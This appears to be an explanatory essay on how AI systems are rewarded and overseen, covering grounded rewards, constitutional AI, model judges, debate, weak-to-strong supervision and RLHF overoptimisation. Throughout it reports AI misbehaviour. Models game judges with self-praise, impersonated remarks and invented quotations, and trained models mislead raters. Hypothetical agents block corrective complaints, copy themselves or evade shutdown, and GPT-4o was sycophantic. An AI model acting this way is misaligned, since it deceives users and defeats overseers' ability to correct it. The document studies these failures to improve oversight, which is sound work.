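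Silver and Sutton propose instead to use grounded rewards, which are based on the measured consequences of a system's actions. A health assistant might be rewarded according to the user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, a language tutor according to exam results, and a system that designs materials according to measurements of tensile strength. Their best evidence comes from mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more using a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, a proof checker gives a quick and definite result, while a lower heart rate is only a proxy for health.

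They also argue from history. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments. An agent that only imitated people, however clever, would have kept reasoning as its teachers did.

People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting the consequences of an action. Silver and Sutton's examples include a user who reports whether a cake tasted good or how much a headache hurts. An expert who reads the cake's recipe can only predict how it will taste. Similarly, a reviewer who approves a merge in the database after reading the two records is prejudging it, while a customer who phones because her husband's invoice arrived in her name is reporting what the merge did.

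Someone must still decide which of the many measurable outcomes should count. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could do this under the user's guidance. The user asks for something broad, such as "improve my fitness", and the network combines suitable measurements into a single reward. A minimal version would be

r = w₁ × steps + w₂ × sleep

with steps in thousands a day and sleep in hours a night. If both weights start at 1, the agent prefers the harder of the two plans below. The user then reports feeling exhausted, the network raises the weight on sleep to 2, and the agent switches to the moderate plan.

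| Plan | Steps (thousands) | Sleep (hours) | Reward with equal weights | Reward when sleep counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard training | 12 | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Moderate training | 8 | 8 | 16 | 24 |

Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. At the lower level the agent acts to raise r, and at the upper level the network changes the weights to raise the user's satisfaction. A few complaints can then guide much learning that nobody supervises. The user keeps the final say over the standard, but the network partly sets it by turning "fitness" into steps and sleep. A user who cares most about climbing the stairs without pain may never find out that the formula leaves this out.

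### Discovery and the supply of goals

In *AI Creativity and Discovery* (2026), a recorded talk, Sutton applies to generative AI an old joke about a reviewer who says that the good parts of a piece of research are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He thinks a model's output is good when it follows the training data and novel when chance leads it elsewhere, and that the model cannot tell which new outputs are worth keeping.

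Discovery, on his account, combines variation, evaluation and selective retention. Natural selection and science both work this way. A model that writes sixteen versions of the duplicate-removal function supplies the variation. The programmer's tests evaluate them, and the company retains the best. Without the tests, the company would be no more likely to retain an excellent function than a poor one.

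A person can do the evaluating in discovery, so the system doesn't have to judge itself. Sutton's example is someone who has a model produce a batch of pictures and keeps their favorite, which he counts as a discovery by the process as a whole. He says that full autonomy, which does require the system to judge itself, will come only with "an explicit provided goal available to the system". He wants scientists to share their goals with AI systems so that the systems can evaluate their own work. This is the plainest form of the modest reading, because people supply the goal and the system measures itself against it.

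The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* (2026), a report on the talk, notes that the criticism does not apply to language models equipped with search, tools or verifiers. It also calls it an open question how far such systems can go beyond programming, games and other clearly testable tasks.

Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Sutton, makes a similar argument in the Sequoia Capital interview. Engineers who train self-driving cars in a simulator have to find and fix the places where it differs from real roads. Javed proposes that the agent instead learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. People would then no longer check facts about roads, but they would still choose the destination.

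The closest support for the bolder reading is what Sutton told Patel. Asked what reward a general learning agent should have, he said that "the reward function is arbitrary". In chess the reward is winning, and for a squirrel it may be getting nuts. He would add a reward for understanding the environment better, but a designer would have to choose that too. A theory that works with any reward gives no reason to prefer one the system picked.

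Patel then suggested giving AI systems sound values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on, and called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future develop as one person wants. He expects power to pass eventually to AI systems or to people enhanced by them, though he said that change should be voluntary. Sutton's doubts about anyone's right to set the values of the future apply equally to developers who would let their own system's values prevail, since nobody else has agreed to that either.

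### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make reinforcement-learning agents pursue what their designers intend, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn from experience. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that their plan for steering such agents will fail. An agent whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps could increase that reward by forcing the user to exercise under threat of death, or by drugging the user to sleep longer. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the agent could attach it to a paint shaker.

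Letting the user adjust the weights does not satisfy Byrnes, because he thinks every available reward function would lead a capable enough agent to behave dangerously. The fitness example also shows why an agent might resist the adjustment. Under equal weights, hard training earns 17 points a day. If the user complains, the weights change and the agent will follow the moderate plan, which earns only 16 by the original formula. An agent that maximises the original formula and can foresee the change therefore loses a point a day by not blocking the complaint.

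Judging plans by a learned estimate of value is TD-Gammon's great strength, but it is also a weakness, because the real reward corrects the estimate only after the agent has acted. In backgammon, a bad estimate means a lost game. Byrnes points out that the correction comes too late if an agent of this kind planned to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its reward.

Byrnes grants that developers do well today by training an agent, watching what it does and, if they dislike the result, switching it off, changing the reward and trying again. He expects this to keep working until agents can anticipate being switched off and plan around it. His forecast is about agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. He is less worried about current language models, which get much of theirs from human text.

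Silver and Sutton partly answer this concern in their paper. A system with a fixed goal of making paperclips might consume the Earth, they write, but if its reward responded to signs of human concern, the reward could change long before that. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when they see someone exploiting them. Experience in the physical world also takes time, as drug trials do, which may slow a system's improvement. They admit that autonomous agents give people fewer chances to intervene, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

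The reply is convincing for an agent whose mistakes are gradual, visible and reversible, such as a fitness assistant that tires its user out. It doesn't answer Byrnes's central point, which is about agents able to prevent their own correction. Silver and Sutton also leave open which quantity the agent would ultimately maximise. If it is the current formula, the agent has a reason to block complaints that would change it. They mention that the user's feedback could instead be the overall objective. The agent would then accept new weights, but it could gain by pressuring or flattering the user into reporting satisfaction. The physical brake hardly applies to software, where a test may take seconds.

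### Judging an apology

All these proposals need an outcome to measure, and some judgements don't have an obvious one. Suppose the database merges a married couple's records and sends the wife's private medical bill to her husband. If the company writes to her to apologise, there is no obvious measure of whether the apology was adequate.

An apology needs a test that corresponds to sitting in Sutton's treatment of chairs, and the company could measure whether customers stay after receiving one. Suppose it tries one letter that admits the fault and explains it, and another that admits nothing but includes a $50 voucher. If 70% of customers stay after the first letter and 80% after the second, the second earns the higher grounded reward. The system has learned something true about keeping customers, but the second letter is hardly an apology.

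Asking the recipient of the apology, as Silver and Sutton would ask the person who ate the cake, is an improvement because she knows what the mistake did to her. But she is not quite the final authority on the apology, as she would be on whether a cake tasted good to her. She might accept a poor letter because she is tired of the matter, or reject a good one because she is still angry. Whether the letter was adequate also depends on what the company did and what it owed her.

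If the system cannot verify that an apology was adequate, then by Sutton's principle it cannot know whether it was, and people must go on judging. But people know a good deal about apologies without any equivalent of the sitting test. They learn it by arguing about cases and changing one another's minds. Sutton could count such argument as verification, but a system that checked its work this way would depend on human judgement again, which he set out to avoid. Or he could say, as he told Patel about language models, that without a goal there is "no right thing to say". The company would then have to decide whether its apologies are for keeping customers or for owning up to mistakes before the system could start measuring.

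## The middle position: people write the standard and machines apply it

A company that cannot measure whether an apology letter is adequate can still write down what it expects of one. For example, the letter must name the mistake and must not offer money in place of an explanation. A language model can then mark thousands of letters against those instructions. People set the standard, the model applies it, and developers decide whether to accept the trained system. This mostly satisfies the argument from authority, because people still choose what counts as success. They also don't have to read every letter, but the company now depends on how the model interprets the instructions.

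### Training from written principles

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed this approach. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model that had been trained with human feedback only to be helpful, then trained it further in two stages.

In the first stage, the model corrected its own drafts. One request was for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's draft recommended an app. Given a written instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, the model wrote that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might break the law. It was then instructed to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and its revision advised against the plan. The researchers repeated this cycle several times per request,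 drawing a principle at random each time. They then used supervised learning to train a model to give the final revisions directly, so the revisions served the same purpose as a programmer's reference programs.

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to the same request, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. Under one principle, published by Anthropic (2023), the better answer is the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. A reward model trained on these choices then scores the assistant's answers in reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues replaced only the human labels for harm with model-made ones, and still used human preferences to teach helpfulness.

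About ten principles replaced the tens of thousands of human labels that developers usually collect for this work. In comparisons, crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels. Part of this gain may reflect a change in the standard. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, so the assistant learned to give them. For the new comparison, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

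That change shows that, with a written standard, developers who want a different assistant can edit a sentence and have a model relabel the data instead of collecting thousands of new human judgements. Outsiders can also read and summarise ten principles, which nobody can do with tens of thousands of labels. Bai and colleagues admit they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and think a wider group of people should revise them.

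Anthropic still trains its models from a written standard, but a much longer one. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the version published in January 2026 at over 35,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* says that the company uses the document at various stages of training and that Claude itself uses it to construct training data. Azar (2026) reports in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the document is also used in training to rank responses. It relies more on reasoning from principles than on rigid rules, but keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons.

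A model that applies a general principle also settles part of the standard. For example, if it is asked which of two apologies a wise and polite person would send, it has to decide whether such a person would enclose a $50 voucher. More specific criteria leave it less to decide.

### Grading against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking an answer, often with a weight for each. Suppose a model submits a function for removing duplicates that merges two customer records if they share an email address, a surname and the first three letters of the first name. The company has written four criteria, and a second model reads the function and scores each criterion 1 if the function meets it and 0 if not.

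| Criterion | Weight | Mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges the records of one person whose name has two spellings | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Keeps two people who share an email address separate | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Saves a copy of every record it deletes | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Has comments that explain the rule | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.8 |

The reward is the weighted sum of the marks, 0.8, and training uses it like any other reward. The model loses a fifth of the points for deleting records without a copy. Tests that only compare output lists would miss this mistake.

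Developers use such rubrics at scale. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes training a model to predict what a computer terminal, website or phone will show after each action, so that other models can practise on the predictions. A judge model marks each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The average is multiplied by five to give a reward between 5 and 25. Some tasks also have a program that checks the prediction and awards either 0 or 25, and the team combines rubric and program in a ratio of nine to one.

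Two simpler rewards worked less well than scoring each quality separately, which gave the model steadier guidance. In one, the judge chose whether the new prediction or one from the untrained model was closer to the real output. Training was slow because the judge's choices became unstable when both predictions were plausible. In the other, the judge had to decide whether a prediction could have come from a real machine. This barely worked because the judge too often rejected predictions almost identical to the real output.

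### What model judges get wrong

A model that applies a written standard also applies preferences that are not in the standard. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. The study also found that model judges favour their own answers and are influenced by an answer's length and its position in the comparison.

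These biases do more damage in training than in a single comparison. If a judge slightly prefers long apologies, a person reading its marks can allow for that, but reinforcement learning will keep making the letters longer as long as longer letters score higher. A judge's preference for its own writing matters most when it compares its letters with someone else's, since it may rank its own above a clerk's. When it ranks only its own letters, that preference gives none of them a general advantage, although it may still favour the one closest to its usual style.

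The Qwen Team found that its model exploited the judge by adding self-praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. The model also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. The duplicate-removal function could get a higher score in the same way if it included a false comment that it saves every deleted record. A judge that accepted the comment would raise the score from 0.8 to 1.0, even though the function still wouldn't save the records.

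In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model supplies the reward. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the fixed judge, and they used the true answers only to measure accuracy. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or another participant. About 90% of its answers contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

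A model's writing can also get worse while its scores improve. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to write short stories, which a judge scored against a fixed rubric. The scores rose almost to the maximum, but the model's win rate against its untrained version stalled early, at around 55–65%. The trained model repeated itself more, and some of its stories contained stray fragments of other languages. In a separate test, they trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then declined.

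### Reference answers, independent judges and audits

A system can't raise its score by praising itself when a program checks the facts. The Qwen Team's checking programs give no reward for confident phrasing, and its judge must use exact match to grade any content that has one right answer. The team also passes only the prediction to the judge, without the model's reasoning, and reports that these measures were effective. The company could likewise check its third criterion by running the function and looking for the saved records.

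Rewarding a model for matching true answers works better still, where such answers exist. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the model that peaked at 72.6% under the judge reached 77.3% when they rewarded it this way. But developers most need a model judge for tasks that have no answer key, such as writing an apology.

For such tasks, Motwani and colleagues keep changing the criteria, aiming to move on before the model starts exploiting any one of them. A frozen copy of the untrained model judges the trained model's stories in pairs. On each criterion, a story's reward is the share of the others in its group that it beats, so beating five of seven earns 5/7. Every 100 steps the researchers add a criterion, which receives half of the total weight, and the older criteria split the other half equally. The stories continued to improve for more than 1,000 steps. On a benchmark of health advice,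 the method raised the untrained model's score by 14.6%, while training with a fixed rubric raised it by 8.3%.

Comparing answers in pairs does not always help. When Kenton and colleagues showed their judge two solutions at once, the model exploited the judge faster than when it saw only one. This may depend on the task, because a story is hard to mark on its own, while a solution to a mathematics problem is right or wrong regardless of what it is compared with.

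Motwani and colleagues tested whether the gains were real by using judges that had played no part in training. GPT-5.2 chose the trained model's stories over the untrained model's in 69.3% of comparisons, DeepSeek V3.2 in 65.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 59.2%. Agreement among three companies' models makes it less likely that the trained model had only learned one judge's taste. But when Claude scored stories against a rubric, the trained model got 40.0 and the untrained one 40.8, so the same judge's verdict depended on how the researchers asked for it.

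They also had three professional annotators read 500 pairs of stories each. The annotators preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. This is the study's best evidence that training improved the stories and not just their scores, because people judged the stories directly.

An audit has to cover what the trained system produces now. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that many reward models become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format changes, and that their accuracy on a standard test may not predict how well they work in training. A judge that did well on last year's apologies may therefore misjudge letters that a model has since learned to write for it. Audits also assume that people can recognise faults, but people make mistakes even with work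 they understand. A manager who can't read code can't audit the function without help.

### Debate

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise work they could not judge unaided. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person, or a weaker model, decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is easier to refute than to defend.

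Suppose one model tells the manager that the duplicate-removal function keeps couples separate. The other replies that Maria and Marco Rossi share an email address, a surname and the letters "Mar", so the function will merge them. The manager can check this case without reading any code. The judge that gave the function full marks on the second criterion was wrong, and the correct score is 0.4.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that tested the idea with 507 people. Each participant saw two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, chose the one that seemed true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition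 called consultancy, a single model argued for one of the statements, true or false, and answered the participant's questions. Accuracy in that condition fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could explain.

The debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve than the consultancy group had. A judge who chooses correctly between two options 57.6% of the time would still provide a poor training signal. Accuracy rose to 65.3% when groups voted after the debate, with more weight given to confident members. Individual judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of judgements reached that level.

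Weaker AI judges improved less after reading the debates, and some got worse. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant, and Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their experiments, a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. They compared this with letting the strong model defend its solution without a critic. In three of the five pairings of strong model and judge, adding the critic made the judge endorse wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as without the critic.

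In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct solution. Once the judge had a critique, it also checked the work less and summarised the critique as if it were testimony. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it recognises correct solutions better than the judge does and the judge verifies its claims, but they call this a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. A manager who accepted the point about the Rossis without checking it would fail the second condition. Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique gave almost all the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

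The weakest judges may do better with less conflict between their advisers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate. Two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse, probably because they could learn something from the conflict.

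These experiments tested debate as an aid to judgement. Kenton and colleagues used it for training. In their mathematics experiment, one model learned two roles, solving problems and criticising the solutions. The fixed judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes accepted the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with true answers as the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

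(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This is more useful than two extra points of accuracy to developers who lack true answers, because they cannot tell when to stop training.

The critic also created problems. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every exchange by writing at length, which the judge favored. The researchers had to cap critiques at between 50 and 150 words, but a cap can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for disputing solutions, and by late in training it rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply repaired much of the damage. This qualifies Elasky and colleagues' finding that further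 rounds add nothing, at least for weak judges in training.

Neither experiment trained a model on the verdicts of human judges. Carro and colleagues used human judges but did not train a model. Kenton and colleagues did train one, but the judge was also a model, and the problems had definite answers.

### Weak supervisors and strong systems

Weak-to-strong supervision studies whether a capable model can learn more from a weak supervisor than the supervisor knows. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the standard procedure, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers train a small model on correct labels, have it label new examples, and train a large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also train a copy of the large model on correct labels to see what it could have achieved. The performance gap recovered is

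PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

A value of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the large model's final performance.

Training a large model on a weak model's labels gives widely varying results. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports tests in which the weak models labelled text unlike their own training data. In one test, the weak Llama model was right 68.17% of the time, the large model trained on its labels 68.60%, and the large model trained on correct labels 72.15%. Training on the weak labels therefore recovered 0.43 of a possible 3.98 points, or 11%. With Qwen models it recovered 30%. The best method, which used three weak supervisors, recovered 75% with Llama and 86% with Qwen, but some alternatives left the large model worse than its supervisor. *Contrastive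 Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) finds larger improvements when the two models are close in size, which is discouraging for people who hope to supervise systems far more capable than themselves.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how oversight fares as that gap grows. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent, and rated both sides with the Elo system from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

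p = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

so an overseer 400 points behind in a particular game wins one time in eleven. General ability carries over differently to each game. In debate, where the overseer is the judge, more capable models judged better but were no better at misleading a judge.

The researchers also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every link must hold, so three links that each hold 80% of the time succeed together only 51% of the time. For a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability, they estimate these chances of success:

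| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The chances fall further for stronger systems. The games are simplified, and the hidden faults in the code were often obvious to people, so the figures are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting failures. Debate does much better than the other methods, but Engels and colleagues assume that the two debaters really oppose each other, and warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. If neither model mentioned Maria and Marco Rossi, the manager would approve the function.

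## Can people recognise success when they see it?

When the manager approves a function that merges Maria and Marco Rossi, the company gets one faulty function. If the approval is also the reward, training makes the model more likely to write other functions with the same fault. The positions described so far differ first on how well people recognise success. The argument from knowledge depends on people's verdicts being good evidence of what they want, while Sutton's argument starts from the limits of what people can check. People have less to do under the middle position, but it still relies on them to audit the results.

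### Why approval rewards persuasion

Suppose a model answers questions about a company's records, and each answer earns 1 if a rater accepts it and 0 if not. The model can write plainly, or persuasively with confident wording and plenty of supporting detail. In either style, it is right 60% of the time and raters accept 90% of its right answers. They accept 5% of its wrong answers in the plain style and 30% in the persuasive style.

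| Style | Reward from right answers | Reward from wrong answers | Average reward | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 0.56 | 4% |
| Persuasive | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.66 | 18% |

The persuasive style earns 0.10 more reward per answer, so training favours it even though it does not make the model right more often. Developers who watched only the approval rate would see it rise from 56% to 66% and conclude that the model had improved.

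The model could even become less accurate and still gain. If it is right with probability a, the persuasive style earns

0.9a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.6a

which is more than 0.56 whenever a is above about 0.43. A persuasive model that is right 45% of the time therefore earns more than a plain one that is right 60% of the time.

Even in the persuasive style, though, correcting a wrong answer raises its expected reward from 0.3 to 0.9. At accuracy a, the persuasive style adds 0.25(1 − a) to the expected reward, which falls to about 0.01 when the model is right 95% of the time. The reward therefore strongly favours finding the right answers when the model can, but a model that can't find them can raise its reward only by being more convincing.

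### The 2024 experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model built from people's judgements.

In the first task, a small model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, another small model wrote programs for difficult problems. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts, and they didn't know whether an answer came from the model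 before or after reinforcement learning.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

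| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after training | Raters' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

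The trained model's programs were harder to read than the earlier version's, so the programming students relied more on testing. The raters had not become careless, as the students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests. But one program passed all four of its rater's tests and only 26.8% of the full set. In the reading task, the trained model's arguments contained more convincing made-up evidence and consistently supported one answer, whereas the earlier version's sometimes supported both.

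Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Accuracy improved, and the raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the damage.

### A partly failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the experiment's code. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The model that answered the questions saw passages cut so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. It therefore learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time and argue for it.

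Chandna and colleagues then re-ran the version that used general preferences, with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or re-run the other two versions.

The original researchers defend their design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They say that many companies cut long inputs to save computing power, and that raters with little time cannot check a long document anyway. These reasons make the set-up relevant to careless or hurried training, but the 24-point increase is still not a fair estimate for training in which both the model and its judge can see the evidence.

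The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Even so, Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The reward came from two easy tests, so the result shows that a model trained to pass a check as shallow as the raters' own can learn to get past the raters too. Chandna and colleagues also accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

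### When the predicted score and the true score part

Most training adds another source of error, because the reward comes from a model's prediction of what raters would say. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimise too far against such a prediction. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and called its score the gold score. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this model, trained smaller reward models on most of the labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller models' scores.

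One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest predicted score. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves a model from its starting point by the KL divergence, which compares the new probabilities of its answers with the old ones. For this method it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The first term raises the score and the second eventually pulls it down, with a peak at d = α/2β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At d = 3, or the best of about 22,000 answers, it has fallen to 0.75. The predicted score keeps rising throughout, so developers who look only at that score see steady improvement.

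Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall that followed the formula R = d(α − β log d). Gao and colleagues fitted their formula for choosing among answers to data with up to 1,000 answers per request, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random errors alone would not explain the downturn. Suppose the predicted score is the true score plus unrelated noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. Choosing answers with higher predicted scores would then still raise the true score, on average by half as much as the predicted score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra words no longer help.

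Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, and that correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation.

More ratings do help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the improvement that M comparisons can support. If K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, the gain grows roughly as

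√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation. More comparisons raise the limit, but slowly, since √log M increases by only about 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000. In experiments over that range, a √log M curve explained 95–99% of the variation in the best gold scores. It fitted almost as well when Aouad and colleagues randomly reversed a third of the labels.

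In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual precaution of penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early. It gave no better gold score at a given distance, though they warn that other settings might change this. Collecting fresh comparisons as the model changes should help more. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting training into k rounds with a new reward model in each adds βd log k to the gold score, where d measures the distance from the starting model and β is a fitted coefficient.

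All these remedies bring the predicted score closer to the raters' verdicts. Gao and colleagues state that they did not measure the gap between those verdicts and what people really want. If raters accept 30% of wrong persuasive answers, even a perfect reward model will predict the same 30% acceptance rate. The random noise in Aouad and colleagues' experiment is a milder problem than a shared weakness for persuasive writing, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons.

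### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 showed the effect of rewarding approval. OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

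OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of a ChatGPT update that made the model more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the primary reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed one signal at a time, so it remains uncertain how much the clicks contributed.

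The tests before release also relied partly on approval. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their clicks, their preferences between answers and how they used the product. The results were good, as were those of most automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Because the reward and the test both used clicks, they shared the same weakness, and the test could not reveal that the reward had gone wrong.

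The case also supports human judgement, because some experts who had spent a lot of time with the model noticed the problem before any metric showed it. A user who clicks thumbs up or down, by contrast, is rating a single answer. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Evidence on persuasion

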